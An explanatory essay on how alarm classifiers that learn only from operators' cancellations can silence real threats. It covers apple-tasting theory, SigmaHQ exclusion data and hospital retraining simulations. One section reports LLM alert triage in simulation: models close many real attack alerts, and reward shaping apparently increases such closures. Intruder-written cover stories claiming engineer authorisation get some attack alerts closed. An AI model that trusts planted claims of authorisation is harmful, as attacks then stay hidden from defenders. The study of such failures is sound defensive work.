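If *e* is 20% in every group, a model that learns these shares will underestimate every probability by a fifth. It will still rank the groups correctly, and an engineer who knows *e* can correct for the error by lowering the threshold by a fifth.

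But *e* can differ between groups. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 alarms concern unknown programs, and 8 of those are real. The other 800 concern staff accounts that log in from a new place, and 2 of those are real. The two mistaken cancellations could be spread evenly, on average, or both could fall on the logins:

| | Truly real | Labelled "real", mistakes spread evenly | Labelled "real", both mistakes on logins |
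|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown programs | 4% | 3.2% | 4% |
| Logins from a new place | 0.25% | 0.2% | 0% |

The overall mistaken-cancellation rate is 20% whether the two mistakes are split evenly between the groups or both fall on the logins. With an even split, both groups still raise alarms at a threshold of 0.1%. If both mistakes fall on the logins, the model has no example of a stolen account and learns that such logins are never real events. The logins then raise no alarms at any threshold above zero. They become a silenced group, a set of similar events that no longer raises alarms because of earlier cancellations.

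The second pattern is likely because operators cancel alarms that look harmless, rather than cancelling at random. The real events they cancel will therefore tend to be those that look most like ordinary activity. Accurate labels would help a model most on these events, since an obvious attack would get a high score anyway.

Many real intrusions look ordinary. Seven of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues traced between 2018 and 2022 used a legitimate user's account. The centre's researchers often log in from other institutions and countries, so a stranger who does the same with a stolen password doesn't stand out.

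Attacks also differ in how many alerts they set off, and so in how many chances operators have to label them correctly. The intruder who got in through the database account set off 1,101 alerts, and operators could have cancelled hundreds of them and still left plenty of correct labels. Another attack, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, set off only one alert on a day with 24,921. If an analyst in a hurry had cancelled that alert, the whole attack would have been labelled a false alarm.

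There is little direct evidence that human mistakes cluster this way. In the exercise that Moosmann and colleagues ran, two of the twelve analysts made five of the nine wrong judgements, and nobody misjudged the easiest case, a scheduled security scan. The mistakes were unevenly spread, but nine are too few to establish a pattern.

### When the operator is a language model

Researchers can replace the operator with a language model and test it on far more alarms than a person would review. Canale (2026) did this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated company network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. The simulator records which events belong to attacks, so the results don't depend on an analyst's opinion.

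In the main test, the detectors produced 114 alerts over a day and a half, of which 49 were false and 65 were real. For 59 of the real alerts, the model's evidence included at least one attack event. The model could close an alert if it classified the alert as benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts closed | about 92% | about 90% |
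| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

The second row gives mistaken-cancellation rates of 53% and 36%, although the first row alone would make the operator look excellent. The third row is a little better because some attacks raise several alerts, and an analyst needs only one uncancelled alert to find the attack.

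If the company trained its detector on these closures, about 41% of the "false alarm" labels from Flash-lite would be wrong, because it closed about 45 false alerts and 31 that showed it an attack. For Gemini 4 the figure is about 32%. The share would be much smaller at a real company, because the simulation has 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people. But the models would be no better at recognising an attack, and the wrong labels would be harder to notice, as in the example with 992 cancellations.

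Running the model again may not expose its mistakes. When Canale repeated the triage stage, none of the 169 verdicts changed. Two tired analysts will sometimes disagree, which gives a supervisor something to look into. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the detector readily learns it because the training labels are consistent.

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage, and left ten of the simulator's 26 attack types out of its training data. The model wrongly closed 11% of alerts from attack types it had seen and 36% of alerts from those it hadn't. A second pass through the same training data cut these figures to 2% and 13%, so the error rates depend heavily on the length of training, but they were higher for unfamiliar attacks both times. Mistaken cancellations didn't cause these errors, because the training labels came from the simulator's own records.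 A detector trained on the model's closures would get its least accurate labels for new kinds of attack.

What a closure means also depends on what the model was rewarded for. In a further stage of training, the small model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and nothing for sending one to a person. With an attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and earned half a point for sending it on. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing earns (1 − *p*) − *p* points on average, and sending it on earns 0.5 × *p*. Closing is therefore the better choice when:

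***p* < 0.4**

A model that followed this rule perfectly would close an alert to which it assigned a 39% chance of being an attack. Under the cost rule for thresholds, that treats a miss as only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The model wrongly closed 36% of the unfamiliar attack alerts before this training and between 43% and 86% after it, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the reward may explain the increase but could not test this directly. Storing such a closure as "false alarm" discards the model's uncertainty and records that there was no attack.

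The small model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because its training examples all used that number. An engineer therefore couldn't have used the confidence scores to choose which closures to keep.

Attackers can also supply the innocent explanation themselves. In another test, a program wrote text into fields that an intruder would control, such as the command line, and tried again if the model did not close the alert. Plain instructions to classify the alert as benign rarely worked. Cover stories worked better, such as a claim that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed without this added text, the program got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. With Gemini 4, it got 17% closed at the first attempt and no more in the next three. If the system learns from these closures, attacks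 that carry false claims of authorisation become training examples of harmless activity.

Canale's recommended design sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close the rest only at high confidence. With Gemini 4 as the model, the detectors found 127 attacks over three simulated periods, and the model's closures hid none of them from the analysts, but its closures hid four attacks in three new periods.

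This is a large improvement, and it may be good enough for the analysts' queue, but the closures could still cause problems as training labels. In the first three periods, Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, which did no harm only because every attack had another alert that stayed open. In training, those 109 alerts would be labelled "false alarm". A detector that learned from them might give lower scores to similar alerts, including the ones that had kept the attacks visible. Canale did not train a detector on the closures, so the experiment can't show how fast that would happen.

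## Why a silenced alarm stops producing corrections

A wrong label does limited damage if later labels can outweigh it, as they usually can in ordinary supervised learning. Engineers collect events regardless of how the model scores them, someone labels every event, and training compares each score with its label. This process eventually reveals both missed events and false alarms. If the model scores a theft at 0.2 and a routine backup at 0.9, the label "real" pushes the theft's score up and the label "false alarm" pushes the backup's score down.

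An alarm classifier that learns from its operators receives labels only for events on which it raised an alarm. When operators cancel alarms for one kind of event, the classifier lowers its estimate of the probability that such events are real. Once the estimate falls below the alarm threshold, the classifier stops raising alarms for these events, so operators no longer check them and it receives no more labels. The estimate then stays the same even if it is wrong.

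Banks have the same problem, because a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, describe how a model that wrongly turns down good applicants can get stuck in a "self-fulfilling" loop, because the bank never makes the loans that would prove it wrong. Wrong approvals do get corrected, since the bank sees the defaults. Raising an alarm corresponds to granting the loan. When a group of events raises too many alarms, operators cancel them and the estimate for that group falls, but when it raises too few, there is no feedback to bring the estimate back up.

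### Ninety-one cancellations in a row

Suppose large uploads at night are so similar that the system treats them all alike. If 2% of them are thefts and the threshold is 1%, every one should raise an alarm under the cost rule. But the system has to estimate the 2% figure from the operators' decisions.

A common way to do this starts from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible share is before any decisions come in. A Beta(1, 9) distribution works as if the system had already seen ten of these uploads, one real and nine harmless. After *n* alarms, of which operators confirm *s*, the estimate is:

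**(1 + *s*) / (10 + *n*)**

The estimate starts at 10%. If operators cancel every alarm, it is 1/(10 + *n*) after *n* cancellations. It falls to 5% after 10 cancellations, 2% after 40 and exactly 1% after 90. The 91st lowers it to 1/101, or 0.99%, and the next upload raises no alarm. From then on the system misses every theft in the group, which is about 20 a year if the company has 1,000 such uploads a year.

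The chance that 91 uploads in a row contain no theft is 0.98^91, or about 16%. In that case, the operators were right to cancel all 91 alarms, and it was only by chance that the first uploads contained no theft. If operators also cancel a fifth of the real events by mistake, they confirm only 1.6% of the alarms, and the chance of 91 straight cancellations rises to 0.984^91, or about 23%.

If every upload were labeled, the effect of the bad luck wouldn't last. The next theft would come about 50 uploads later on average and raise the estimate to 2/151, or 1.3%, which is enough to restart the alarms.

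A confirmed theft early on doesn't guarantee safety either. Each confirmation means that it takes 100 more alarms to reach silence, so with one confirmation the alarms stop if operators have cancelled all but one of the first 191. To include these later crossings, follow the quantity *n* − 100*s*, which has to climb to 91. A cancellation raises it by 1 and a confirmation lowers it by 99. Let *r* be the probability that it ever gets one step above its present level. Either the next decision is a cancellation, or it is a confirmation and the quantity has 100 steps to climb:

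***r* = 0.98 + 0.02 × *r*^100**

The probability of climbing all 91 steps is *r*^91. The second column below comes from solving the equation numerically, using 0.984 and 0.016 instead of 0.98 and 0.02 for the operators who make mistakes.

| | Silent after the first 91 alarms | Silent at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Operators are always right | 16% | 23% |
| Operators cancel a fifth of real events | 23% | 39% |

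A company with 50 groups like this one could therefore expect to lose 11 or 12 of them eventually, even with perfect operators.

These figures assume that the real share stays at 2%, that uploads are independent of one another, that operators decide every alarm and never confirm a false one, and that the estimate changes after each decision. They also assume that what the classifier learns about other events doesn't affect this group. Real thefts often come in bursts, which would make long quiet stretches more common than in the model.

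The starting distribution matters even more. A Beta(10, 90) distribution has the same average of 10% but counts as much as 100 earlier events. It would take 901 straight cancellations to silence the group, and the chance of that is about 1 in 80 million. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) notes that in simple examples of this kind, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of initial samples.

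More initial data helps less when the true share of real events is close to the threshold. Even with the Beta(10, 90) start, a group in which 1.1% of events are real has about a 17% chance of going silent at some point. Such a group is barely worth an alarm under the cost rule, so each wrongly silent event does little harm on average, but the harm continues for as long as the events do.

### How general the problem is

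Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove a similar result for a larger family of models, including logistic regression. They study a greedy learner, which always acts on its current best estimate and retrains on the resulting labels. In their example, a tenth of all events belong to a group that shares no features with the rest, and the group's true value is just above the cut-off. Random noise in the labels can push the estimate below the cut-off, and the learner then has a constant probability of never getting another label for that group. Its total loss grows in proportion to the number of events, even if it starts with a random sample of labelled events.

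The proof depends on the lack of overlap in features. In the logistic regression from the backup example, night-time and daytime uploads share the weight for "large upload", so a confirmed daytime theft would raise that weight and could bring night-time uploads back above the threshold. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that most notable successes of greedy learners come from linear models of this sort, while those choosing among unrelated options typically have some probability of permanent failure. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) derives a minimum probability that a greedy learner succeeds, which depends on how much the recorded features vary.

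So a detector that shares weights across many kinds of event is less likely to get stuck than one that keeps a separate count for each. But the shared weights also let the cancelled backup alarm lower the theft's score.

Raising an alarm for everything during an opening period reduces the risk but can't remove it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that, when outcomes are yes-or-no, any fixed number of opening trials per option leaves some chance that the best option fails in all of its trials and the learner never tries it again.

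### Apple tasting

The theory of one-sided feedback is called apple tasting, after *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. In the standard model of online learning, an algorithm accepts or rejects each item and finds out the right answer either way. In apple tasting, it finds out only if it accepts the item.

Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe a packing plant where a worker looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. Tasting shows for certain whether the apple is rotten, but the plant can't sell a tasted apple. An untasted apple goes to market, and the worker never learns whether it was rotten. Tasting a good apple corresponds to a false alarm, and sending a rotten one to market corresponds to a miss. Grant and Leslie also apply this to credit card fraud, where a company promptly learns whether a payment was fraudulent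 only if it pays someone to investigate.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over *T* events, if one fixed rule that the learner doesn't know gives the right answer for every event. This limit can grow in three ways, depending on which rules are possible.

- **It can stay below a constant.** Suppose every kind of event is real except one. The system can raise an alarm every time until a false alarm reveals the exception, and it then makes no more mistakes.
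- **It can grow like √*T*.** Suppose every kind of event is harmless except one, and there is no limit to the number of kinds. Staying silent would work well with full labels, because the first miss would reveal the real kind. With one-sided feedback, a system that stays silent can miss it every time.
- **It can grow like *T*.** Some sets of rules are so flexible that the answers so far don't narrow down the rest. The system then keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, and full labels wouldn't prevent it.

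With full labels, only the constant and *T* rates are possible, so the √*T* rate results from one-sided feedback. The example that produces it, a rare threat among many harmless events, resembles the conditions in which most alarm classifiers operate.

For that example, Raman and colleagues give a simple method in which the system counts how often each kind of event has occurred without an alarm. When the count for one kind reaches *r*, the next event of that kind raises an alarm, and the answer determines whether all later events of that kind raise alarms. Over *T* events, this produces at most *T*/*r* false alarms, *r* misses and one further mistake. The limit on the total is lowest when *r* = √*T*. Over 10,000 events, that means up to 100 false alarms and 100 misses, plus the one further mistake.

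Raman and colleagues count both kinds of mistake equally. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the sum to minimise is *T*/*r* + 99*r*, and the best value of *r* falls from 100 to about 10. The system should then accept up to 1,000 false alarms over the 10,000 events to have at most 10 misses.

A detector has to take events as they come, but an investigator searching stored logs can choose which to examine next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner with that freedom. They find four possible growth rates, including a new one of at most log *n* for *n* events. By their criteria, the example with one rare threat still has a rate of about √*n*, so even an investigator who chooses the order must check events that will mostly turn out to be harmless.

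### Why some alarms should probably be false

In the upload example, the estimate was 1/101 when the alarms stopped. The 1% threshold implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which we can count as a loss of 1 unit. If an alarm has probability *p* of being real, raising it instead of staying silent gains an average of 99*p* − (1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 1, units. At *p* = 1/101 this is −1/101, so one more alarm means an average loss of about a hundredth of a unit.

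That alarm would also produce a label. By the estimate, the label has a 1 in 101 chance of being "real", which would raise the estimate to 2/102, or just under 2%, and make every later alarm in the group worth 0.96 units. If *k* more uploads follow, the label is worth at least *k* × 0.96/101 units on average, which is more than the loss of 1/101 if *k* is 2 or more. Stopping after 91 cancellations is therefore a mistake unless the company expects almost no more of these uploads, and the system could calculate this without being given the true share of 2%.

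*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) solves this one-group model in general. The best cut-off is lowest when there are few labels and rises towards the ordinary threshold as they accumulate. If later results count for less than present ones, it can eventually be best to stop raising alarms for good, because the remaining benefit no longer outweighs the harm. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of raising an alarm, however bad the record.

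Helmbold and colleagues found a method that works for many kinds of learner, and Raman and colleagues proved that it works. The method starts with a learner designed for full labels, which would miss at most *M* events before getting everything right. Whenever that learner would stay silent, the method raises an alarm anyway with probability √(*M*/*T*), where *T* is the total number of events. For 10,000 events and *M* = 4, that probability is 2%, which adds about 200 alarms. These extra alarms catch about one in 50 of the events the learner would otherwise miss. The learner needs to see four such events, so on average it misses fewer than 200 along the way.

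These extra alarms fall evenly on all silent events, including those that are almost certainly harmless. Grant and Leslie instead use Thompson sampling, which raises more of them where there is little evidence. Before each decision, the system draws one value at random from the distribution of plausible shares and acts as if that value were true. In the upload example, the distribution after 91 straight cancellations is Beta(1, 100), and the probability of drawing a share above 1% is 0.99^100, so about 37% of uploads would still raise an alarm at the point where a system that used only the average would have gone silent. After 300 straight cancellations, about 4% would. Grant and Leslie prove that the extra loss from learning this way grows only slightly faster than √*T*, and their method outperformed competing methods on simulated data.

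However, Jiang and colleagues mention that Sculley tested the method from Helmbold and colleagues on spam filtering and found it less effective than a plain greedy learner. Random alarms may do more harm than good where the greedy learner rarely gets stuck. Spam is also far more common than theft, so a spam filter sees both spam and legitimate mail all the time.

### When the operator gives the wrong answer

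In the apple-tasting theory, a worker who bites an apple always learns whether it is rotten. An operator's decision about an alarm is a less reliable label, and the theory offers little help when labels are wrong.

Raman and colleagues do cover what they call noisy labels, where no rule in the set gets every event right. They show that a learner can still do nearly as well as the best rule, with a number of extra mistakes that grows only a little faster than √*T*. This helps when identical-looking uploads are sometimes thefts and sometimes backups. But their proof still defines a mistake as a disagreement with the label. If operators always cancel alarms for one kind of theft, a system that learns to ignore it makes no mistakes by this measure.

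The upload example shows how much operator error the system can tolerate. If operators cancel a fifth of the thefts, the estimate moves towards 1.6% as labels accumulate, which is still above the threshold. If they cancel more than half, it moves below 1%, and further alarms strengthen the wrong estimate. A stronger starting distribution would delay this but couldn't prevent it. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite had an error rate this high in Canale's simulation, where it closed 53% of the alerts that showed it an attack. At that rate the estimate would settle at about 0.95%.

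*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) classifies learning problems by what each action reveals. Apple tasting belongs to the easy class because tasting gives complete information. If the learner has no way to observe the loss from one of its actions, no algorithm can keep its mistakes from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. An operator who cancels every alarm without opening it puts the system in roughly this position, because the operator's response is the same for a theft as for a backup.

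The theory also understates the harm of extra alarms, because it counts each one as a single mistake, however many came before it. In a real operations centre, each extra alarm also lengthens the queue, and operators who are short of time may then misjudge other alarms.

### How precision can rise while recall falls

Suppose the unlucky run of 91 uploads has happened. In the following year, the company has 1,000 large uploads at night, 20 of them thefts, and 200 bursts of failed logins, 20 of them password attacks. To isolate the effect of silencing the alarm, we assume that every operator decision is right. The table compares that year with what would have happened if the uploads had kept raising alarms.

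| | Uploads still raise alarms | Uploads are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,200 | 200 |
| Real events that raise an alarm | 40 | 20 |
| Real events that raise no alarm | 0 | 20 |
| Precision | 40 / 1,200 = 3.3% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| Measured recall | 40 / 40 = 100% | 20 / 20 = 100% |
| True recall | 40 / 40 = 100% | 20 / 40 = 50% |

Measured recall is the number of real events that raised an alarm divided by the number of real events on record. If events get onto the record only by raising an alarm, the two numbers are the same and the result is always 100%. An engineer reading the company's figures sees that the workload has fallen to a sixth, precision has tripled and no attacks have been missed, even though the system misses half of all attacks.

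Testing a new version on old confirmed events can often reveal a loss like this. If the company had ten confirmed upload thefts on record and the new version raised no alarm for any of them, the engineer would know that something was wrong. In this example, though, the classifier stopped raising alarms for these uploads because operators had never confirmed one as a theft, so the old records contain no confirmed upload thefts to test. If operators mistakenly cancelled alarms for real thefts, the test could even mislead the engineer, because those thefts are labelled "false alarm" and the new version's silence on them would count as an improvement.

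### What can restart the alarms

The loop lasts only while alarms are the only source of labels. Sometimes a theft is discovered without an alarm, as when a customer finds stolen files for sale or a bank asks about a payment. If somebody traces the theft to the upload and adds the case to the training data, that single report raises the estimate from 0.99% to 1.96% (2/102), and the alarms restart.

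Alon and colleagues show with an example how valuable outside reports can be. A police officer chooses one of several places to stand each day and receives a report each evening of every crime committed that day. The officer never learns whether standing somewhere prevented a crime there, but can still learn where to stand about as efficiently as with complete information. Reports about missed attacks are rarely so complete. They can arrive months late, and a theft that nobody notices produces no report.

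A report also raises the estimate much less if the system labels every event without an alarm as harmless. Suppose there have been 1,000 silent uploads. Correcting one of those labels gives an estimate of 2/1,101, or 0.18%, and it would take 11 reports to get back above 1%. An engineer can avoid this by leaving silent events unlabelled.

A second detector can replace an outside report if it detects the theft by other means, such as monitoring server activity after a login. Even if it caught only a tenth of the upload thefts, it would catch an average of one theft per 500 uploads. But the operator has to connect its alarm with the upload that raised no alarm, and the second detector must not have learned from the same cancellations. The other alarms that accompanied nearly all of AACT's wrong closures could also supply the missing label, if someone passes it back to the model.

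Changes in the company can restart alarms by accident. If the IT department replaces the server with one that has a different name, the new server's uploads may no longer match the silent group, and the estimate for them starts again at 10%. Letting old cancellations expire has a similar effect in this model, because the estimate drifts back towards its starting value. Expiry may not restart alarms in AACT, where a category with no history has an investigation rate of zero.

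Other changes leave the loop intact and make it more harmful. Suppose only 0.5% of the uploads used to be thefts, so silencing the alarm was the right decision. If a criminal group then starts to target the company and the share rises to 2%, the uploads still raise no alarms, so no new labels arrive and the estimate doesn't change.

Continued sampling produces labels without relying on luck or on a victim coming forward. If a random 2% of the silent uploads raise an alarm anyway, the company gets one label for every 50 uploads. Since one upload in 50 is a theft, catching the first theft takes about 2,500 uploads on average, and about 49 others go unnoticed before then. Sampling every tenth upload would cut that to about 500 uploads and 9 missed thefts, but would raise five times as many false alarms per upload.

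## What has been measured in retrained models and tuned rules

To measure this loop in a working system, a company would need a record of the real events that raised no alarm, and few companies have one. Companies also rarely publish their detection rules, because an intruder could use them to work out which activity goes undetected. But SigmaHQ is a public collection of about 3,100 intrusion detection rules, written by people from many organisations, and it keeps every earlier version of each rule. Dhananjeyan and U used it to count how often the maintainers add and remove exclusions.

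### Nine years of exclusions

One of the rules raises an alarm when a program reads the memory of LSASS, a Windows process that holds login details. The rule also lists programs that do this for harmless reasons. In November 2021 a maintainer added one line to the list, giving the location of taskhostw.exe, a Windows program. After that, the rule raised no alarm when a program at that location read the memory.

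Dhananjeyan and U looked for changes like this in 8,234 revisions of 2,355 rules, made between December 2016 and April 2026. For each revision they compared three numbers before and after: the exclusion conditions (*E*), the values listed inside those conditions (*V*) and the conditions that select events in the first place (*S*). A revision counts as adding an exclusion if:

**(*E* rises, or *E* stays the same and *V* rises) and *S* does not rise**

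The taskhostw.exe change raises *V* by one and does not affect *E*. The requirement on *S* leaves out revisions that both make a rule detect something new and add an exclusion to keep the new part usable.

By this test, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 ended up wider. In 31% of the additions, the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, which is easy to overlook because the rule's structure stays the same.

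To validate the test, one rater read 120 of the revisions without seeing the maintainers' comments. Among the revisions that the test had flagged, the rater reached a decision on 58 and agreed with the test on 48, a precision of about 83%. If that precision holds for the whole collection, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions are genuine.

The estimated recall of 91% is less secure. It comes from 35 revisions that the test had not flagged. Only 13 of these were from the largest group, the 5,861 revisions that the test classed as leaving the exclusions unchanged. The rater found no missed exclusions among the 13, but if a fifth of the 5,861 were missed exclusions, a sample of 13 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The true number of additions could therefore be well above 1,360. The rater also couldn't classify 27 of the 120 revisions, because the text of a change doesn't always show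 whether it narrows a rule or just rewrites it.

The maintainers' comments provide a separate check. Where Dhananjeyan and U could match an added exclusion to a single comment, maintainers gave a reason such as "false positive" or "noisy" in 31% of the comments, compared with 3% for revisions that neither add nor withdraw exclusions. Many of these exclusions therefore did begin with a false alarm, although most comments are too short to tell.

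### How long an exclusion lasts

An exclusion from January 2026 was only about three months old when the data ended, so nobody can say whether it will last three years. Leaving out such cases would distort the result. Long and Evans, who studied the same collection earlier, found that maintainers who reversed a change typically did so within 114.5 hours. That figure excludes changes that nobody reversed, so it doesn't measure how long changes last overall.

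Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, deals with this by using each case for as long as it was under observation. Suppose maintainers add 100 exclusions and remove 10 of them within a year. Of the other 90, 40 are only a year old when the data end. Researchers can follow the remaining 50 for another year, in which maintainers remove 5. The survival rate is 90% in the first year and 45 out of 50, or 90%, in the second, so the chance of lasting two years is:

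**0.9 × 0.9 = 81%**

Counting the 85 exclusions still in place would give 85%, because this treats the 40 recent ones as if they had already lasted two years.

Dhananjeyan and U could follow 1,584 exclusions in this way, of which maintainers later removed 203.

| Time since the maintainer added the exclusion | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
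| 3 years | 86.7% |

About half of the removals came within six months, and very few came after two years. The typical rule was 492 days old when it received an exclusion, so most exclusions were not part of a new rule's early tuning.

The 86.7% figure is safer to treat as an estimate than as the lower bound Dhananjeyan and U consider it to be. Their method counts an exclusion as removed when the rule's totals fall back to where they were before it was added, so the removal of a different exclusion can produce a false "removal". The method can also miss a real removal if a maintainer replaces one exclusion with another in the same revision, because the totals don't fall.

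One rule flags programs that load a Windows file used to manage backup copies. Backup software loads this file routinely, and ransomware loads it just before encrypting a disk. The rule has gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 are still in force. Maintainers replaced the other three with different spellings of much the same exclusions. In October 2022 the rule also gained an exclusion for every program in the Program Files folders, where most Windows software is installed. According to a comment, users should replace this exclusion with the names of the programs they run. The broad version has stayed in the public rule for three and a half years, although some users may have narrowed it in their own copies.

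Dhananjeyan and U tested whether maintainers review an exclusion sooner when no other rule could catch the attack, and found no clear difference. They identified such rules by their tags, which refer to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones for some technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other rules. A comparison of the two survival curves gave *p* = 0.49, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

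There is no sign that maintainers prioritize the exclusions that matter most. But they removed only eight exclusions in the smaller group, so the true removal rates could differ by half without the test detecting it. The rules' authors also choose the tags themselves, and nobody checks their choices.

People wrote all of these exclusions, and no model learned any of them. The study did not observe any company using the rules, or any attack that an exclusion hid. Many exclusions have probably lasted because the harmless program is still in use and the exclusion is still right. But the study does show that people seldom remove an exclusion, even though they only have to delete a line. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that maintainers usually review a rule because it has raised an alarm, and an exclusion prevents the alarm that would have prompted the review. This is the one-sided feedback described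 in the previous section, with a maintainer in place of a model. The timing of the removals fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it.

A system that turns cancellations into exclusions would face the same problem if it relied on people to remove the exclusions. The result is weaker evidence about retrained models, because later examples can shift the weights again without anyone deciding to reverse an earlier change.

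### Hospital models that create their own false alarms

Most of the evidence on retraining comes from simulations with hospital records. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. They trained models on data from 1996 and 1997 to predict which patients would die, then updated them every year until 2019.

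In the simulation, a false alarm can cause the death it predicts. If the model predicts death for a patient who would have survived, and the doctors trust it, they give only palliative care and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, and the model learns from that record at the next update. Only false alarms can change a label, because a patient wrongly predicted to survive gets treatment and dies anyway.

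In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive with treatment. The models started with a false positive rate of 20%, so they would wrongly flag 180 of the 900. If the doctors always trust the model, the hospital records 280 deaths, 180 of them caused by the model. At the next update, the model learns that patients like those 180 die, and it flags more patients who would survive with treatment.

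When doctors trusted the model completely, its false positive rate grew with repeated updates, and Adam and colleagues could identify no limit to the growth. The rate grew more slowly when doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. In another version of the simulation, doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, because the second model's rising threshold made it look more accurate on the old data used to set the doctors' trust.

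As in the upload example, the amount of correctly labelled data made a large difference. In one test, the false positive rate of a model trained on 100 records rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new records. The rate of a similar model trained on 1,000 records was still 5.1% after 440 new records.

The errors that increased were false alarms, so these results are not evidence that retraining suppresses alarms. In the clearest case, a logistic regression kept ranking patients in roughly the same order but flagged more and more of them, which normally means missing fewer deaths. The results are relevant here because AUC, a common measure of model quality, stayed stable as false alarms increased. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who dies gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who survives, so it depends only on the ranking.

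*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to income and credit-risk data, and to neural networks of different sizes. This time users always followed the model, which the paper describes as a worst case, and again only false positives could change a label. AUC, the measure used for most results, now fell as wrong labels accumulated. Larger networks lost more than simple models because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did extra harm only when the system discarded older data.

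The 2022 study says that the results would hold "symmetrically" if misses changed the labels instead, but it doesn't simulate this. The same logic applies to an alarm classifier that records every event that raised no alarm as harmless, because each miss becomes a training example that favours further misses. The effect would be the same size only if the proportions of real and harmless events were also swapped. Among the 1,000 patients, a model that missed 20 of the 100 deaths would add 20 wrong "survived" labels to 900 correct ones, whereas the false alarms added 180 wrong "died" labels to 100 correct ones.

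In two of the 2022 experiments, Adam and colleagues tried three methods that search training data for wrong labels. On the income data, all three found random errors more easily than errors that came from the model. On the credit data, none found the model's errors better than chance. Random errors conflict with the labels on similar records, while a model's errors tend to agree with one another. An operator who habitually cancels the same kind of real event would produce equally consistent errors.

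The other experiment compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. The model retained more of its performance when a random half of its errors were kept from becoming labels than when a stricter threshold halved its errors. A stricter threshold removes only the borderline errors and leaves the most confident ones in the data.

In both studies, the best practical remedy was to retrain without any record that the model had flagged. A hospital can do this because it also learns what happened to the patients whom the model didn't flag, but a system that learns only from cancellations would have no training data left.

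### When the alarm prevents the event

Alarms can also change labels by prompting treatment that works. If a hospital model correctly warns that a patient is about to die, and treatment saves the patient, the record shows someone with worrying test results who survived. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023), using data on 130,000 patients from the same Boston hospital and from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York.

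To test retraining, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and retrained the model after each one. They varied the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that staff acted on and that saved the patient, from 0 to 75%. After every update, they reset the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths.

| Share of correct warnings that prevented a death | Survivors wrongly flagged, average over all updates |
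|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 50% | 59% |

The largest loss the study highlights came after a single update at the 5% rate, when the model wrongly flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly does not flag, fell from 44% to 27%, a relative drop of more than a third. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity in the published version fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

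False alarms grew here too. Mount Sinai's summary of the research, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, warns of false alarms, unnecessary testing and higher costs. But in their simulation, Vaid and colleagues set the threshold to keep recall at 90%, so any loss of quality had to appear as extra false alarms. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, so a hospital that kept its old threshold would have received fewer warnings, and some of the missing warnings could have been for patients who then died. Vaid and colleagues don't report how many, but they found that both recall and specificity fluctuated widely for patients who arrived after an update.

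Successful treatment may not explain all of the loss. The reported results also assume that staff neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as safe, and that these patients die. Because the model gives these patients low scores, the threshold must fall to catch 90% of recorded deaths, and that alone would flag more survivors.

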